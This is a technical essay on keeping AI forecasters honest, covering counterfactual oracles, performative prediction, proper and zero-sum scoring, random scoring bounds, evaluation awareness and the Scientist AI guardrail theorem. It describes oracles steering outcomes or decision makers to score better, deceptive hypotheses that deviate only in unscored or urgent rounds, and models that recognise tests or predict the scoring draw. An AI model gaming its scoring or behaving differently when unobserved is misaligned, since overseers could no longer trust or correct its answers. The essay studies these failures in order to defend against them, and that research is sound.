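Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The input consists of 26 numbers, which are all 0 except for a 1 that marks the company in question. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers react, and

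profit = 0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × forecast.

The network learns only from rounds with an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted its mean squared error against the number of such rounds. The error falls to zero in rounds with an erasure, but not in rounds in which people read the forecast.

Under the reaction rule, the second curve should level off at a mean squared error of about 19, or a typical error of about 4.4, if all the companies come up equally often. Once the network has learnt that a company would make a profit of b without a forecast, it forecasts b. Publication then raises the profit to 1.3b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b.

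The experiment shows that the two kinds of round can have different correct answers. It doesn't test whether the design would restrain a capable oracle, because the network does no planning and none of its outputs could lead to its release.

### What the answer leaves out

Take the company that would make a profit of 6 without a forecast. By the reaction rule, publishing a forecast x leads to a profit of 4.2 + 0.6x:

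| Published forecast | Resulting profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The trained oracle forecasts 6, and the company makes 7.8. The only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that stays correct after people read it, is 10.5, the solution of x = 4.2 + 0.6x. If only one investor knows the reaction rule, that investor can correct the published 6 to 7.8 and be right. But if all investors make this correction, they act on a forecast of 7.8, and the profit rises to 8.88.

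Scoring the published forecasts instead would bring back the original problem. With squared error, the oracle would do best to announce 10.5. With the score 2oF − o², its expected score would be 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows without limit, so it would announce the highest number it could. The two scores differ only by F², which has no effect on the best answer after an erasure but changes it greatly when the answer influences F.

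The main objection to the counterfactual oracle is that its answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, but the people who act on it have read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the premise that they never learn it is false from the start. The answer can therefore be wrong for them if the outcome depends on what they believe.

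This objection is strong for the investor, who wants to know next quarter's actual profit, but much weaker for warnings. Holtman points out that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified pandemic example. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. No forecast is therefore self-consistent. If the government also does nothing when it hears no forecast, a counterfactual oracle predicts many infections, which is the warning the government needs.

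### Reporting a set of forecasts

Heitzig would rather have a self-consistent answer, but there may be several. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1, the probability of success becomes 0.1. The same is true of 0.8 and 0.9, although 0.8 is unstable because nearby forecasts lead away from it. The founder's question doesn't determine which of these numbers the oracle should give, so by picking one, the oracle makes a decision about her future. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use such choices to bring about outcomes it prefers.

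He therefore proposes that the oracle announce a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it declines to answer. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it. Heitzig requires that C consist of exactly the probabilities that can result:

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

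The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this set exists, because enlarging C can only add to the set on the right. One can build it from the empty set by adding f(∅), then the reactions to every subset of the result, and so on, including limits where necessary. In the bank example, if the chance is 0.9 when depositors hear nothing, the first step adds 0.9. Announcing 0.9 also leads to 0.9, so the procedure ends with a single number.

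For the start-up, Heitzig assumes that the probability of success is 0.4 without an answer, and that wide ranges unsettle the founder and pull the result back towards 0.4. The smallest set then contains the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because reactions that start from 0.4 drift down towards 0.1. If the rule must also include every self-consistent number, the set becomes the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

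The result is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Heitzig proves that the answer then runs from the probability if the oracle gives no answer to the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly announcing the latest result. The proof assumes that higher announcements never lower the outcome, that small changes in an announcement have small effects, and that announcing a range never leads to an outcome more extreme than those from announcing the individual numbers in it. Under these conditions, the start-up's interval is 0.1 to 0.4, and the same calculation gives 6 to 10.5 for the company.

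Such an interval accounts for the effect of publication, but an investor may find it too wide to be useful. The rule still requires someone to choose between the smallest set and the variant that covers all self-consistent numbers. They make that choice before any particular question comes up, so the oracle can't use it to steer an outcome.

### Announcements as interventions

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also want answers that take their own effects into account, but they separate predicting from choosing what to announce. Their predictor estimates the probability of success if the system announces q. It treats the announcement as an intervention, so q is set from outside and isn't evidence about the past. Ordinarily, an announcement of 0.1 would suggest that the start-up was already in trouble, but as an intervention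 it changes only the predictions about what happens afterwards.

Each such question has one correct answer given the data and the prior, so the predictor never has to choose between self-consistent forecasts. Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, looks for a value of q that satisfies

q = predicted probability of the event if the system announces q.

For the start-up, the scaffold would find three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow it to prefer a safer forecast, so in the bank example it could announce 0.9 because fewer banks would close. If no self-consistent forecast exists, the scaffold can pick the one that comes closest. In the pandemic example this is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 and much less useful than the counterfactual oracle's warning.

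The disagreement with Heitzig is smaller than it looks, because he objects to a trained system choosing between forecasts for reasons nobody can see, and Bengio and colleagues give that choice to code people can read. Heitzig offers his rule as one possible criterion for the scaffold, though he notes that the scaffold announces a single output while his rule produces a set. For a case like the bank, an openly stated preference for less harm seems better than strict neutrality, but it is only as reliable as the predictor's estimates of harm.

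Both proposals also need accurate forecasts of what would follow announcements that nobody has made. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small test cases in which forecasts affect their own outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle has an advantage because it forecasts the same kind of round that its grader scores.

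### Why a proper scoring rule is not enough

The seemingly simpler approach of publishing every forecast and scoring it with a proper scoring rule generally does not lead the oracle to a self-consistent answer, even if there is only one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show this in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

Suppose that when an oracle announces a probability p for an event, the event's true probability becomes 0.525 + 0.25p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.7, with an expected squared error of 0.21. If the oracle announces 0.8 instead, the true probability becomes 0.725 and the expected squared error falls to 0.205. The forecast is now wrong by 0.075, but the oracle scores better because announcing 0.8 makes the event easier to predict.

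Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one for which only the true probabilities get the best expected score) fails in this way for some reactions. If the reactions are smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also show that, for two outcomes and squared error, the forecast is wrong by at most the slope of the reaction times the forecast's distance from one half. In the example this limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the actual error. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

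For two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, provided the slope of the reaction has a known limit. But the penalty for a given misstatement then varies enormously, so an oracle trained with such a rule might be very accurate near a probability of 2/3 and inaccurate near 1/2. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reactions up to a given slope. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

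Oesterheld and colleagues find better behaviour when training treats each outcome as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. For the company, this means publishing 6, observing 7.8, publishing 7.8, observing 8.88 and so on, with the forecasts converging to 10.5. This process makes the forecasts self-consistent without searching for the outcome that is easiest to predict. The self-consistent forecast it reaches still depends on the starting point. For the start-up, a first announcement of 0.4 leads to 0.1.

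### Conditional forecasts and competing predictors

People can also ask what would happen under each possible response to a forecast. In the pandemic example, the oracle would forecast infections with social distancing and without it. The forecast affects infections only through the government's decision, so once the question specifies the decision, the forecast no longer affects the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the specified variables block every path from the forecast to the outcome.

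The oracle can still influence which response people choose. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker wants a good outcome, which has a probability of 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If it is honest about both actions, the decision maker chooses A and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 0.2 chance but is honest about B, the decision maker chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.56. The oracle scores better by steering the decision maker towards the worse action because that action's outcome is more predictable.

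Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and subtract the average score of the others from each predictor's own score, so the final scores always add up to zero. The decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and picks the action that looks best. Suppose one of two predictors claims 0.2 for action A and the other honestly says 0.5. The decision maker chooses A, and the dishonest predictor's expected score is −0.92 − (−0.69) = −0.22. If both claim 0.2, either can gain 0.22 by switching to the truth. A predictor gains nothing by steering people to a more predictable action, because that raises both predictors' scores equally before the subtraction.

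Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best action and all predictors are honest about that action. The predictors have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but usually no strict incentive to be accurate about them either. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

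In an experiment with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated decision maker, Hudson deliberately trained the predictors to take their influence on the decision into account. Without zero-sum scoring, they became more accurate about the chosen actions but much less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum scoring kept both accuracy and results improving, and it also removed manipulation that a predictor had already learnt.

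Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this method can score forecasts that people have read, and those forecasts describe the world people actually live in. The theorems assume that all predictors know the same true probabilities. The experiment only mildly tested that assumption, using two slightly different forecasts from the same network to represent predictors that disagree. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about individual dishes, so a forecast can still influence what the professor orders.

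### Several oracles and the same question

A counterfactual oracle loses its protection if people can get an answer to the same question elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise the first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), where E₁ is the erasure of its own answer, and this average includes rounds in which people read the second oracle's answer. The intended answer was E(F | E₁, E₂), the average over rounds in which both answers are erased. Holtman's version has the same weakness if the people in the edited world consult another oracle whenever they see a blank screen.

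The company example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each oracle has an erasure probability of 1%, and people consult the second oracle only when the first one's answer is erased. The second oracle is scored only in rounds with no published forecast, so it learns to predict 6. In the rounds that score the first oracle, people usually read the second oracle's forecast of 6, which leads to a profit of 7.8. The first oracle therefore learns to predict 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.78. When people read that forecast in an ordinary round, the profit rises to 8.87.

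The effect is larger when two organisations run separate oracles, each with its own random erasures, and always ask both the same question. In 99% of the rounds that train one oracle, people have read the other's forecast. If both settle on the same answer x, it must satisfy

x = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x),

which gives x = 10.39. Neither oracle ever receives a reward for an answer that people read, yet both end up about 1% below the self-consistent forecast of 10.5.

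In the bank example, this could make a harmful forecast persist. Suppose two oracles both start by forecasting a 0.1 chance that the bank stays open. In most rounds where one oracle is scored, the other's warning is published, so the bank stays open in only about 11% of the scored rounds. Training would then keep both forecasts close to 0.1, although the chance would be 0.9 if depositors heard nothing.

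A shared random event that hides all the answers at once would solve the problem, and both company oracles would then learn to say 6. But everyone who runs an oracle on the question would have to take part, including competitors who may not know about each other.

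## How much of the bound random scoring recovers

A counterfactual oracle trains only on the rounds in which an erasure hides its answer. Wei Dai therefore describes it as supervised learning that never stops, with training rounds chosen at random. Paul Christiano had described the same arrangement in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Wei Dai explains that Christiano's system does what it predicts a person would tell it to do and consults the person only in randomly chosen rounds. The draw comes after the system has decided.

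Developers more commonly collect and label data, train a system on them and then deploy it. Christiano notes that this can fail if the world changes, which makes the data less relevant, or if the data contain coincidences that don't last. For example, suppose a forecaster trains on bank records from a period of low interest rates, and two hypotheses fit these records equally well. When interest rates rise, one correctly gives a typical bank a 0.9 chance of staying open, and the other gives it 0.1. If training ended with the old records, the odds between the hypotheses never change again. If every new round has a 1% chance of becoming training data, the first round used for training after the rise comes after 100 rounds on average. In the rain example, one such observation had a 0.9 probability of reversing odds of 3:1.

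A fixed training set also gives a deceptive hypothesis an obvious point at which to deviate, when the data end. If the training rounds are drawn later, there is no such point, because any round may still be chosen for training. Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on its training data must also behave well on the rest, as long as it can't predict the draw. Dai adds that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly while it is adjusting to a change.

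### A bound for randomly scored rounds

How badly it can perform in total has a limit if the system is a Bayesian mixture. The bound below is a derivation from the mixture bound, not a published theorem. It assumes the following:

- The grader scores each round with probability ε, independently of the past, the answer and the outcome.
- The mixture changes its weights only after scored rounds, though its hypotheses may use the record of all earlier rounds to make their forecasts.
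- Each hypothesis gives the probability of each outcome if nobody reads the answer. The true hypothesis μ is on the list, with prior weight w.

Let d be the mixture's KL error in some round, measured against the true probabilities for an unread answer. If the grader scores the round and the outcome is a, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the truth by μ(a)/ξ(a). The expected logarithm of this factor is d. If the grader doesn't score the round, the weight stays the same. So, in each round,

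expected increase in ln(weight of the truth) = ε · d.

This logarithm starts at ln w and can't rise above zero, because no weight exceeds one. The expected increases therefore add up to at most ln(1/w), and

expected total error over all rounds ≤ ln(1/w)/ε.

With w = 2^−20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1,386 nats, compared with 13.9 for passive prediction. The expected number of rounds with an error of half a nat or more is at most about 2,770, of which about 28 are scored.

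Random scoring multiplies the bound by 1/ε, but the bound still grows slowly with w. If the truth took another 10 bits to describe, the bound would rise by 693 nats, or half. The same change multiplied BoMAI's bound on the mentor's involvement by about a thousand. Unscored rounds don't change the weight of the truth, so the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is still at most 1%.

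A deceptive hypothesis can bring the total up to the bound. In passive prediction, a single deviation by the simulation hypothesis from the earlier example added 13.9 nats to the total and left the hypothesis with no weight. With random scoring, such a hypothesis keeps its weight until the grader scores one of its deviations. If it deviates in every round from some point on, the first scored deviation is on average the hundredth, so the expected total is 100 × 13.9 = 1,386 nats.

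All these errors are measured against what would have happened if nobody had read the answer. The published forecast of 6 that led to a profit of 7.8 therefore counts as perfect, and the bound doesn't limit how often, or by how much, published forecasts miss in this way.

### Results on label-efficient prediction

Learning theorists study a similar trade-off under the name label-efficient prediction. The learner predicts in every round but sees the outcome, or label, only when it asks. *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) considers N experts who each predict 0 or 1, one of whom is always right. The learner follows the majority of the experts it hasn't yet seen make a mistake. Whenever these experts disagree, it asks for the label with probability p.

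If the learner is wrong and asks, it can discard at least half of the remaining experts, which can happen at most log₂ N times. Before each of these occasions it makes an average of 1/p − 1 mistakes without asking. The expected number of such mistakes is therefore at most

(1/p − 1) · log₂ N,

or 1,980 for 2^20 experts and p = 0.01. The factor of 1/p appears for the same reason as in the bound above.

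Helmbold and Panizza also show that an adversary can force a learner of this type to make a number of mistakes that grows like 1/p. With a million rounds and 10,000 labels, the adversary divides the rounds into 30,000 blocks of about 33. In each block a different expert predicts 1 and all the others predict 0, and the adversary picks at random which of these 30,000 experts is always right. The learner has at most a one-in-three chance of receiving a label in that expert's block. Without one, it follows the majority and is wrong in every round of the block, so it makes at least 22 mistakes on average. Halving the number of labels doubles this figure.

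A learner can do better by asking for labels more often when the experts disagree more. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023), the learner asks with probability 1/log₂(1/A), where A is the share of the remaining experts who are in the minority. It always asks if they are evenly split, half the time if a quarter dissent, and one time in 20 if one in 2^20 dissents. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most log₂ N, or 20 in the example, the same limit as for a learner that sees every label.

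In principle, operators could apply this idea to an oracle by hiding its answers more often when its hypotheses disagree. But they would lose the answers to those questions, and they couldn't predict how many. They would also need to know how the weight is divided among the hypotheses, which nobody can determine from a neural network.

If no expert is perfect, the learner can only aim for low regret against the best one. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed number of labels. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* describes a forecaster that observes each outcome with probability ε and divides the losses it observes by ε, so that its estimates are right on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, it uses at most m labels in n rounds and has a regret of at most

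8n · √(ln(4N/δ)/m).

For a million rounds, 2^20 experts and δ = 0.01, this is about 356,000 with 10,000 labels and about 35,600 with a million. Using a hundredth of the labels therefore multiplies the regret bound by 10, compared with 100 for the mixture. But with a fixed share of labels, the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the mixture's limit of 1,386 nats covers an infinite future. The mixture's total stays within that limit because the truth is assumed to be on the list. The regret bound doesn't need this assumption and holds for any outcomes.

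Castro and colleagues note that flipping a coin to decide when to ask is optimal in the worst case. In easier cases, far fewer labels are enough. If the best expert's error rate is always at least 0.5 lower than every other expert's, their method needs about 4,000 labels in a million rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), an earlier version of the work by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, shows that about (ln n) · (ln ln n)² labels in n rounds are enough for the average regret per round to fall to zero in the long run. For a million rounds, that is about 95 labels, ignoring constants. If an oracle's operators let the scoring rate fall in the same way, the total error would no longer be bounded, because the derivation divides by the lowest rate.

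### Decision markets

Random scoring also resembles a method for decision markets, in which people forecast the result of each available action and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. Nobody can check the forecasts for the actions not chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues that such a market gives a strict incentive for honesty if and only if the decision is random and every action has a positive probability.

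The market has to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Boeken and colleagues prove that this division keeps a proper scoring rule proper when forecasts influence the decision, and they give an example in which it fails because some action has no chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the result as giving a forecaster the same expected payoff as a separate market for each action would.

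In Hudson's example, the good outcome had a probability of 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B, and an oracle scored better by claiming 0.2 for A. Suppose the decision maker now takes the better-looking action with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. After the division, the oracle's expected score is the sum of its scores for the two actions, regardless of which looks better. Honesty now scores better than the false claim, with −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.26 against −0.92 − 0.56 = −1.48.

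To keep the oracle honest, the decision maker must sometimes choose an action with a worse forecast, an inefficiency that *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid. In the example, this lowers the chance of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.4975. Individual scores also become erratic. If the decision maker takes action B and the outcome is good, an honest oracle's score is ln(0.25)/0.01, or about −139.

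For a counterfactual oracle, the two actions are publishing the answer and hiding it. Dividing by ε is unnecessary because the answer doesn't affect the chance of an erasure. The drawback for users is that one question in a hundred goes unanswered.

### A single harmful answer

With ε = 0.01, people read an average of 99 answers before the first scored one, and there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 rounds is scored. If one answer is enough to cause a catastrophe, there is a 99% chance that people will read it under random scoring. The design removes the reward for giving such an answer, but it doesn't stop a hypothesis that favours the answer for some other reason.

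A good record gives only limited reassurance. Suppose the grader has scored 1,000 answers and found no serious fault. If the rate of faults is steady, we can be 95% confident that it is below 0.3%. But people have read about 99,000 other answers by then, and at a rate just below 0.3%, nearly 300 of them would be faulty.

Random scoring is therefore best suited to low-stakes situations, which Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines as those where we care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over long periods matters. This requires, among other things, that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process or seize control of resources before retraining corrects them.

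His formal version compares a system with an aligned one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the total value, assuming that the system is aligned from then on. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions between collecting data and using a system trained on them. The goal is a total loss of order

ρ · k · √T.

For example, suppose a million decisions are worth up to one unit each and k = 100. If ρ is one unit, the loss is of order 100,000, or a tenth of the total. If a single decision can destroy 1,000 units, the formula gives 100 million, which is more than the total at stake, so meeting the goal guarantees nothing. Standard gradient descent provably meets a bound of this form only when the loss function is convex, which it isn't for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, but his argument is heuristic.

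The usefulness of the mixture's bound depends on the stakes in the same way. If no answer can do more than $1,000 of damage, the 2,770 or so rounds with large errors cost at most about $2.8 million, which may be acceptable for a forecasting service with many customers. If one answer could lead people to release a dangerous system, limiting large errors to about 2,770 rounds isn't enough protection.

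### Slow deviations and late outcomes

Serious harm is possible even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still get worse gradually if people don't understand what each piece does.

The bound allows many small errors. A forecast of 0.522 for an event with a true probability of 0.5 has an error of about 0.001 nat. In passive prediction, the bound would allow an error of this size in about 13,900 rounds. With random scoring at ε = 0.01, it allows about 1.4 million. At 1,000 answers a day, the errors could continue for almost four years instead of two weeks. A bias of two percentage points is harmless in most single forecasts, but it might matter a lot if it always favoured the same company or party.

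Late outcomes weaken the guarantee. Suppose the result of each scored round arrives D rounds later. One way to keep a guarantee is to run D separate mixtures in rotation, so that each has the result of its last round before its next turn. The bound of ln(1/w)/ε applies to each mixture, so the total bound is D times as large. Latency is also a multiplying factor in Christiano's formula.

For an oracle that answers 1,000 questions a day about profits 90 days ahead, D is 90,000 and the bound is about 125 million nats. The factor of D can make the bound far too high. In the earlier example, where a deceptive hypothesis started to deviate in every round, the first scored deviation came after 100 rounds on average. With the delay, its result arrives about 90,000 rounds later, so the total error of a single mixture is about 1.25 million nats, or 1% of the bound. But people would have read about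 89,000 wrong answers before the first correction, compared with 99 without the delay.

### When a system can guess the draw

The derivation requires that nothing available to the hypotheses helps to predict the draw. If the chance of scoring varies from round to round, the same steps give

expected sum of (chance of scoring × error) ≤ ln(1/w),

where the chance takes into account everything the hypotheses can use. Errors in rounds with a low chance of scoring therefore count for very little.

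Suppose an oracle's operators schedule erasures for 1% of questions, but cancel 999 out of 1,000 of the erasures scheduled for urgent questions because they need the answers. The chance of scoring an urgent question is then 10^−5, so a hypothesis that deviates only on urgent questions can produce up to 13.9/10^−5, or about 1.4 million, nats of error. If the operators always cancel the erasure, urgent questions never become training data and there is no bound on the errors in them. The hypothesis only has to distinguish urgent questions from others, which requires no information about the random draw. Urgent questions may well be the ones where a wrong answer does the most harm.

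Questions without a measurable answer cause the same problem. The automatic grader can't score a forecast of how historians will judge a war, so a hypothesis can deviate on all such questions without losing any weight. To reduce the delay, operators may also prefer to score questions that resolve quickly, which makes long-range questions less likely to be scored.

The draw can also be predictable. Scoring every hundredth question gives the right average rate but no protection against a hypothesis that counts the questions. A pseudorandom generator computes its numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule, so a system that learns both can compute every future draw. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure generator, which is designed to make such predictions infeasible. He may be right about most systems, but using one is a much smaller burden than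 erasing answers.

### Models that recognise tests

Existing language models often notice when someone is testing them. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reportedly saw the rate of recognition rise from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use, and how easily they can recognise particular tests.

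These figures depend heavily on the method. Li and colleagues found that which model produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change how the tested models ranked. Instructions that brought out the ability well in one model could leave others close to chance. A low figure may therefore mean only that the instructions didn't suit the model.

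These measurements come from tests whose content differs from ordinary use. A proper random draw creates no such difference, because scored and unscored questions come from the same stream and the draw happens after the model answers. Even a model that recognised every existing benchmark would have to answer without knowing whether the grader would score it. The measurements do count against any scheme that replaces the draw with a separate set of test questions. They are also evidence that a capable model would notice a flaw in the draw, such as a difference in how operators word the questions they intend to score.

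Partial recognition of scored rounds weakens the bound gradually. Suppose such a flaw lets a hypothesis identify 90% of scored rounds in advance, while it mistakes 10% of the others for scored ones. In the rounds it considers safe, the chance of scoring falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the bound on errors in those rounds rises from 1,386 to about 12,400 nats. To bring the chance down to 10^−5 with the same rate of false alarms, it would have to miss no more than about one scored round in 1,100.

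## Training on a fixed dataset: the Scientist AI proposal

A system can't exploit the choice of scored rounds if none of its answers enter its training data. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor this way. Its developers would collect all the data before training starts, and would never use the effects of deploying the predictor to reward, rank or select it. The predictor is the central part of Scientist AI, a design under development at LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio is scientific director.

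Given statements x and y, the predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true if x is. It is trained to match P_n, the Bayesian posterior after n records. P_n is the forecast of a Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses are causal models, which are programs that specify which events influence which others.

### Separating claims from facts

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it tends to repeat whatever people often write. In the Scientist AI design, software first converts the raw data into two kinds of records. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of an executed program or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain source wrote something at a certain time. For example, the record that a claim appeared on a Flat Earth Society page in 2025 is true even though the claim is false.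 The truth of the claim becomes a separate, unobserved variable, which the predictor has to estimate when it explains why someone made the claim.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider an internet flooded with the claim that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on it would repeat the claim, while a predictor trained on attributed records would mainly learn about the people who write such things. How well this works depends on the quality of the attribution. Suppose a source is three times as likely to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. Ten independent sources then multiply the odds of the claim by 3^10, or about 59,000, but ten sites that copy one source should multiply them only by 3. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the conversion software but don't provide a finished algorithm.

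### What consequence-invariant training forbids and allows

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who forecasts his own team's World Cup results. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. To avoid rewarding such behaviour, Bengio and colleagues require that no part of training depend on the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying the predictor's answers. This requirement covers the objective, the rule for updating the predictor and the choice among its saved versions.

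| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Rewarding the predictor for what happens after people read its answers | Asking it what would happen if people read a given answer |
| Choosing among saved versions by their error after deployment | Choosing among them by their fit to the fixed data |
| Scoring a version by the effects it is likely to have | Using separate code to withhold an answer because of its likely effects |
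| Adding the results of deployment to the current run's data | Adding them to the dataset for a later run |

Training can cover questions about the future without breaking these rules. One possible objective has two parts. The first fits the predictor's beliefs about the past and its causes to the data. The second makes the predictor's forecasts agree with those beliefs while holding the beliefs constant. An error in a forecast therefore can't change the predictor's beliefs about the causes of the data.

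The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be a one-to-one rearrangement of all possible courses of the world that preserves the prior and leaves the dataset and everything that could have caused it unchanged. Let σy be the statement that corresponds to y after the rearrangement, and let σQ be the predictor that answers (x, y) with Q(σy | σx). Consequence-invariance then means that, for every such σ:

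- a predictor satisfies Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for all questions;
- a training objective J satisfies J(Q) = J(σQ) for all predictors;
- a training process is as likely to go from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

The design requires the second and third conditions. The training target satisfies the first, because P_n(y | x) is the prior probability of y, x and the data together, divided by the prior probability of x and the data, and σ changes neither probability. A half-trained predictor would almost certainly violate the first condition, because its errors aren't symmetrical.

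In an example from the paper, a marker starts at 0 and moves one place left or right at each step. It moves right with the probability that the predictor announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every such announcement is self-consistent, so accuracy alone doesn't prevent steering. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by announcing 0.75 everywhere below 10 and 0.25 everywhere above. Exchanging left and right preserves the prior, so an invariant predictor that announces 0.75 at +5 must announce 0.25 at −5. The steering predictor violates this condition because it announces 0.75 at both positions. However, a predictor that always steers back towards 0 satisfies the condition, because its target is the same after the exchange.

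It is less clear how much the formal condition would help in the bank example. A failed bank and an open one have different causes and effects, so they have no simple mirror symmetry. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection grows with the number of relevant symmetries the predictor's questions can express, but don't analyse how many there are. They also leave open the exact relation between the formal condition and the informal rule, and admit that the formal condition is hard to test from a predictor's answers.

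### The theorem on dangerous predictors

The theorem concerns a predictor whose answers pass through a guardrail, a separate piece of code. The designers choose a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of H with and without the release. It withholds the answer if the release would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by α or more. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 30% chance that its answer would lead to harm. If the chance without an answer is 0.1%, the log-odds rise from −6.9 to −0.8, and a guardrail with α = 1 withholds the answer.

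A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering at all. P_n supplies the probabilities for this comparison. To define the two factors in the theorem, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into loss bands, groups with nearly the same value of the training objective:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the networks have random starting weights.
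- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within any band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds because, in each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times its starting value, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how often training reaches each band, so it can't exceed the same limit.

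The following numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose there are only two loss bands:

| Band | Dangerous at the start, per billion | Dangerous after training, per billion | Share of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium loss | 4 | 20 | 10% |
| Low loss | 2 | 100 | 90% |

Here R_shell is 4 per billion and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 200 per billion, or one in five million. The actual probability is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 92 per billion. If C_bad were 250 million, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

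### Whether the two factors are small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users by gradually influencing them. This might require the predictor to misjudge 100 messages to each user as safe. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000. They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

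The intuition assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. A neural network produces all its answers from the same weights, so one mistaken rule, such as "slow influence is harmless", could cause all 10,000 errors. If one in a million predictors within some band is dangerous because it has learnt such a rule, R_shell is at least one in a million.

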